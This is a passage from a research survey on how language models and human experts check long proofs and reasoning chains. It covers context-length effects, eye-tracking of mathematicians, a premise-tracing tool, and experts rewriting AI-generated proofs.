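This is good evidence that the models' mistakes did not come from ignorance of logic. A model that rejected everything would also have scored 100 percent, since every step in the test was invalid, but it couldn't have produced the counterexamples. The cause of the mistakes is less clear, because asking about a step in isolation does more than remove the surrounding proof. It also asks the model to check a step instead of writing one, and it replaces the names of earlier lines with the formulas themselves.

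Some mistakes may have come from looking up the wrong line. Gemini 3.1 Pro once cited premise 16, "if A₄ then A₁₀", together with A₁₀ to derive A₄. This inference is invalid, but premise 15, "if not A₄ then not A₁₀", would have justified the step. In other cases there was nothing to look up, such as when the same model derived a contradiction from A₆ and "not A₇".

A more direct test would have each model check its own failed proofs in full, then compare its verdicts on the faulty steps with its verdicts on the same steps shown in isolation. This would change only the context, not the task. The existing result supports checking a proof in a separate pass after writing it, because a model may readily reject a step it just wrote.

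Models can also be inconsistent when their only task is checking. On several short proofs, GPT-5 correctly rejected a step that applied a rule of logic and also removed a double negation without stating it. On another proof, it accepted a step with the same fault. The difference may come from the surrounding text or from random variation between runs, and one verdict per proof is not enough to tell which.

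### Adding text without adding difficulty

Experiments on problem solving have varied length more carefully. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put a problem's facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, to test whether it could still find them.

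With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24 percent. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by more than half within 7,000 tokens. Barkallah and colleagues call this kind of decline context rot, and it evidently can occur even when the model can still recite the relevant text.

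Two further experiments help separate the effects of length and distance. In one, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler, so it could attend only to the facts and the question, whose positions were still far apart. In the other, they placed the facts directly before the question, which kept the input long but the distance short. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both, so distance and length each seem to reduce accuracy on their own.

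Larger models were much less consistent. With 30,000 blank tokens in the gap, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on grade-school word problems, while Gemini gained 6 points on the same problems. Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on the word problems and 68 on multiple-choice questions. Its much larger drop on one type of question looks more like a problem with the form of the task than a general loss of reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of these effects is probably out of date.

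A later test by Islam and colleagues mixed four useful rules with up to 128 irrelevant ones, which lengthened the input and spread the useful rules apart. Most of their open-weight models remained reliable with 32 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64, and three small models fell to 80 percent with 128. Each figure comes from 20 questions, so a score of 80 percent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58 to 92 percent.

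Checking a step may be harder than these tasks, because a question usually makes clear which facts it needs. In the faulty proof by cases, nothing in the line "x² ≤ 3x" shows that the sign of x matters, so the checker has to recognise this before it can look back for the sign. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved by up to 4 percent on long-context tasks when it first copied out the relevant text and placed it next to the question, but a checker can do this only if it can identify which text is relevant. On the other hand, a checker doesn't have to plan a solution, which may make its task easier.

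### Longer explanations and the tendency to accept

Extra text can also change how willing a judge is to accept an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. On one set of factual questions, only 23 percent of the answers were right.

| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, with reasoning |
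|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

Fluent reasoning made the weak judge more likely to accept an answer, while two of the three stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes. Even the stronger judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes better than the small model that produced the answers in the table. On grade-school problems, the weak judges accepted nearly every answer when they could see the reasoning. This made them seem to improve only because 94 percent of the answers were right.

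Tu and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the reasoning, not how long it was, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of length. In another of their experiments, inserting true but irrelevant facts into a chain made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. This complicates using filler to study length, because filler also makes the writing less coherent, which may make a judge more likely to reject a sound argument.

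### How to vary distance alone

The faulty proof by cases can be a template for an experiment that varies only the filler's position. Each chain states that x ≤ 3, supposes either x ≥ 0 or x < 0, and later multiplies x ≤ 3 by x to get x² ≤ 3x, which is valid only if the chain supposed x ≥ 0. A checker that ignores the supposition will score exactly 50 percent.

With 100 lines of filler, there are three useful layouts:

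| Where the filler goes | Distance from supposition to step | Position of supposition | Position of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the premises | short | late | late |
| Between the supposition and the step | long | early | late |
| After the step | short | early | early |

All three chains have the same length. If accuracy is lowest in the middle layout, distance is the likely cause, because one of the other layouts has the supposition in the same position and the other has the step in the same position. If accuracy is low whenever the supposition comes early, the supposition's position in the text is a better explanation.

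The filler should be correct and should not mention x or open another case. It should also read as a natural part of the proof, such as a short lemma about another quantity, so that the middle layout stays coherent. Only the verdict on the chosen step should count, because counting false alarms in the filler would bring back the effect of chain length. Reporting results separately for the valid and invalid versions would show whether the checker had become less accurate or just more inclined to accept or reject.

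Each step should also appear on its own with its assumptions restated. If a model fails on a step presented this way, distance is not the cause. Running each chain several times would distinguish a real effect from the kind of inconsistency GPT-5 showed.

The experiment would have to be larger than ProofGrid's nested set. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 700 chains in each layout, or fewer if the same problems appeared in all three. A program could easily generate these chains. It could also vary the number of cases opened and closed between the supposition and the step, to test whether errors come from distance itself or from intervening assumptions that are no longer in force.

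## How human checkers cope with long arguments

People supply many of the labels that researchers use to score model checkers, and they usually decide whether a new proof counts as correct. How an argument's length affects their judgment is less well studied. A few researchers have varied the length of a text or recorded where readers look, but experiments that change only the distance between a step and its premises are hard to find for both people and models.

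### Short, medium and long answers

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on length in which 24 professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. The answers were at most 150 words long. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the final yes-or-no conclusion. They sorted the answers into thirds by length and estimated the chance that a participant would judge an answer correctly, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

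| Answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Participants did best on wrong answers of medium length, but the intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length. Each question also came with only one answer, so the difficulty of a question could be mistaken for an effect of its answer's length. Short answers misled people at least as often as long ones, which doesn't fit a steady decline in accuracy as answers get longer.

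Friedman and colleagues tested people on a model's answers rather than on proofs, and the longest answer was about as long as one paragraph of a proof. The planted error was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning just above it. Some participants noticed, but people generally followed the model's conclusion. If readers can miss a contradiction between statements a few lines apart, some of their mistakes can be explained without distance.

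More time or effort may not help much. Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis (2015), in *How do undergraduates read mathematical texts*, found that neither reading time nor a measure of effort based on eye movements predicted how well students did on a comprehension test.

### Where mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. The difference came mainly from moves between neighbouring lines, and the two groups did not differ significantly in longer jumps.

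The mathematicians seem to have been looking for unstated reasons why one line followed from the last. Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of one proof went from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this about 15 more times at lines that needed a justification than at lines that did not, while students did it 5 more times.

That proof was supposed to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the false claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it. A reader can find this error from the false line alone, so the result is evidence of the mathematicians' expertise but not of their skill with distant context.

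The mathematicians may have considered earlier assumptions without making extra long jumps, because the proof had nine lines and a reader can easily remember an assumption over that distance. An eye-tracker records where people look, so it would not detect an assumption recalled from memory.

### Zooming in and zooming out

*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) proposes two strategies for reading longer arguments, based on interviews with nine mathematicians. A reader who zooms in checks how each line follows from earlier ones. A reader who zooms out groups the lines into a few larger moves and asks whether those moves could establish the theorem.

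In one model, a reader who checks a proof line by line has confidence in it equal to the product of their confidence in each step, so it falls with length much as a model checker's pass rate does. Examining doubtful steps more closely raises the product, but in a very long proof even small doubts add up. Readers may therefore get much of their confidence from the overall plan, from examples, or from other experts' acceptance of the proof.

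One mathematician told Weber and Mejia-Ramos that he did not always have time to check how each step followed, even as a referee. He looked for the main idea and, if it worked, expected the details to work too. This may be a good way to judge whether a theorem is true, but not to label individual steps. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most of the theorems are true.

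Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Many mathematicians say they do, but those in the 2012 experiment took on average half their reading time to reach the last line. Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that averages hide differences between readings and that many readings did start with a skim. In *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock (2013) answered that a single early glance is weak evidence of skimming. In one case, the eye-tracker recorded a look at the last line after 0.6 percent of the reading time, but the reader did not return to it until 51 percent had passed.

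Both sides agreed that longer texts might produce different behaviour, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages from their own fields. None turned to the last third of the paper during the first third of their reading time, although 92 percent of mathematicians in an earlier survey agreed that they often skim a proof first. Five read roughly from start to finish with few jumps between distant paragraphs, and three went back and reread particular sections.

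The mathematicians spent 17 to 65 minutes reading as if to prepare a short review, not to check for errors. This may matter little, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. But the reader of the 53-page paper appeared to skip its proofs, according to the notes to *Line Number by Time fixation plots*, a set of figures from the study. He said afterwards that he wanted an idea of the approach. A checker who skips the proofs can't notice that a step on page 40 misuses a definition from page 5.

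### When experts disagree

All 12 mathematicians in the 2012 experiment rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes. They split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the other three, which were also only a few lines long. Some objections were about style, but others were about missing context.

The proof that divided the mathematicians evenly derives the integral of 1/x, which is ln x plus a constant. It uses a limit for eʸ and justifies it only by "properties of e". One mathematician objected that the writer had not said how e and the logarithm were defined. Textbooks often define the logarithm as this integral, in which case the theorem needs no proof. She suspected that the argument worked but couldn't tell what it assumed, and rereading would not have helped because the definition is not in the text.

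In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether a calculus proof was valid and found similar disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which suggests that the disagreement came from different standards and not just from overlooked errors.

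Mathematicians do agree about some proofs, however. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that typical proofs were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. A benchmark of ordinary proofs may therefore have fairly reliable labels, as long as it is clear how much the writer may leave unstated.

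### Planted errors in papers and larger changes to code

Journal reviewers miss most planted errors even in papers of ordinary length. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training helped only slightly.

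Neither trial varied the length of the papers or the distance between related statements. The errors were flaws in how medical studies were designed and reported, such as biased randomisation, and a reviewer could find some of them by reading a single passage. Reviewers may also stop listing problems once they have enough to reject a paper. The trials do show that an expert reader can leave most of a text's errors unmentioned, so the fact that one reader didn't object to a step is weak evidence that the step is sound.

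Code review provides better-known figures on size. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen describes a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, and Cohen recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The lower rate may not mean that reviewers missed more defects, because nobody knew how many the code contained and large changes may include more routine lines. The study also measured the size of a change, not how far a faulty line was from the declaration it depended on, and even a one-line change can break a function in another file.

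### Labelling long model chains

Labelling long chains by sentence takes much more work than labelling them by section. DeltaBench has labels only for sections. Chen and colleagues divided 13 of its chains into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per chain. If these chains are typical, labelling the whole benchmark by sentence would take about 193,000 judgements instead of 20,000.

Sections are also easier to judge because each keeps several related sentences together. But a section label does not identify the faulty sentence, so researchers can't use it to measure how far an error lies from the assumption it violates. Chen and colleagues add that DeltaBench's labels leave out some errors that the model later corrects. A checker that correctly reports one of these errors loses points.

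For their own labels, Chen and colleagues first removed sentences that made no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach." They shared the remaining 1,171 sentences among ten annotators, nine of whom had doctorates or were studying for them. The annotators discussed their disagreements, and one of the researchers made the final decision. The final label does not show whether the annotators agreed at once or argued about it. A test set would be more informative if it kept their original votes, because a model's mistake is less obvious when the annotators split 3 to 2 than when they all agreed.

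Published agreement figures for proofs often measure something coarser than agreement on individual steps. In the Olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, the two human graders' marks correlated at 0.89, but graders can deduct the same number of points for different reasons. Researchers sometimes remove disputed cases, as Barkallah and colleagues did when they kept only the First Proof submissions on which the expert referees agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes some of the arguments that are hardest to judge.

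### A tool for tracing premises

Chen and colleagues designed their premise-extraction pipeline for ReasonDiag, an interactive tool. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who read a chain with errors. Several complained that such chains were too long and had no summary, and four had trouble tracing premises to conclusions, especially where the model had gone back to revise something.

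ReasonDiag places the steps of a reasoning chain along a line and draws red arcs from suspected errors to the later steps that depend on them. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries. When the user selects a step, the tool highlights the premises that lead to it and the later steps that use it, however far apart they are in the text. The original chain stays available beside the diagrams.

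Sixteen people then used the tool on two chains. One of them, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step calculation. The tool had marked the final answer as affected by an earlier error, and she could follow the red path back to the source without rereading every step in between. The error was in a subtraction, where the model borrowed from the thousands digit but did not reduce it.

The other chain was about a baseball player's statistics. Early on, the model gave a figure and marked it as uncertain. In later steps, it dropped that warning and repeated the figure as established fact, with no new evidence. A machine-learning student noticed this by following the premise links back to the original sentence.

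Participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. They gave lower scores for the clarity of the premise links (5.81) and the error arcs (5.44), and one said that with many links it was impossible to tell which steps were connected. All 16 used the tool, so the ratings are not evidence that they found more errors than they would have in plain text. People may also like a display that leads them to the wrong step, which is a risk here because most of the pipeline's flags were false alarms. A fair test would give the same chains to readers with and without the tool, then compare their accuracy and speed.

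Even when the tool finds the right premises, the user has to decide whether the step follows from them. Chen and colleagues report that participants could settle factual errors immediately from the evidence the tool supplied, but that subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

### Experts rewrite two AI proofs

Experts who check an important new proof can write their own version of it. In May 2026, nine mathematicians published their version of an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which put a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) call their version digested, simplified and somewhat more general.

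They organised the argument around two lemmas. The first turns a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into a set of points in the plane with many pairs exactly 1 unit apart. The second uses number theory to supply the lattice elements of length 1 that the first lemma needs. A reader can check each lemma separately and then check that the second provides what the first requires.

That last check depends on the order in which the writer chooses quantities, as in the earlier example with ε and N. The first lemma uses a number u, which reflects how many elements of length 1 the lattice has, and a number v, which reflects how skewed the lattice is. Its argument needs u to be greater than 36v/π and uses a small number δ, which must stay fixed as the number of dimensions grows. Later, the choices that make u large enough also make 1/δ far larger than u. The proof would fail if the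 lemma needed u to be large compared with 1/δ. Alon and colleagues note beside the lemma that it does not, so a reader knows what to look for before reaching the later choice.

The mathematicians also simplified the proof. The model had used many prime numbers and had to balance their number against another growing quantity, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, realised after reading the proof that a single prime was enough. The model had produced the proof in one attempt, and people had improved the exposition with OpenAI's Codex before the mathematicians started work on it.

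Formal checking has since reduced how much a human reader must take on trust. *Beyond the Library* describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof that assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared the statements of these theorems by hand with the original sources. Another team's version, about 33,000 lines long, relies on the same two theorems.

In October 2026, two experts reworked a result that Anthropic's Claude had found. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), presents algorithms for two problems: deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (3SUM), and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP). Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could substantially beat n² steps for the first or n³ for the second. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995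 steps.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that they worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend Claude's algorithm, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. Both researchers had tried similar approaches without success, so they already knew a lot about where such an argument might fail.

The checkers also had less to check from scratch because the result builds on published work. The new part is one algorithm for computing selected entries of a matrix product, which amounts to finding triangles in a certain kind of network. Reductions that other researchers had published over many years, some slightly modified, turn 3SUM and shortest paths into that triangle problem.

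To check that the parts fit together, the reader still needs the exact statement of each result, as with the modules of Pseudo-Formalization. The reductions for whole numbers require only detecting whether a triangle exists, but the reduction that the paper uses for real numbers requires the number of triangles. The new algorithm counts triangles, so it works for both, but a reader who remembered only that it "solves the triangle problem" could not be sure of that.

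Other researchers soon rewrote the argument again in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026). Each rewriting gives experts another chance to notice a false step, and a simpler proof has fewer places where an error could go unnoticed. But these are two successes with correct theorems, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors such experts would miss.

Rewriting also tests the theorem more directly than it tests the original text. If an expert closes a gap while simplifying a model's proof, the published version is sound, but the model's faulty step may never be labeled. Anyone who wants to know whether the model reasoned correctly, or to train it on its own steps, still has to check the original.
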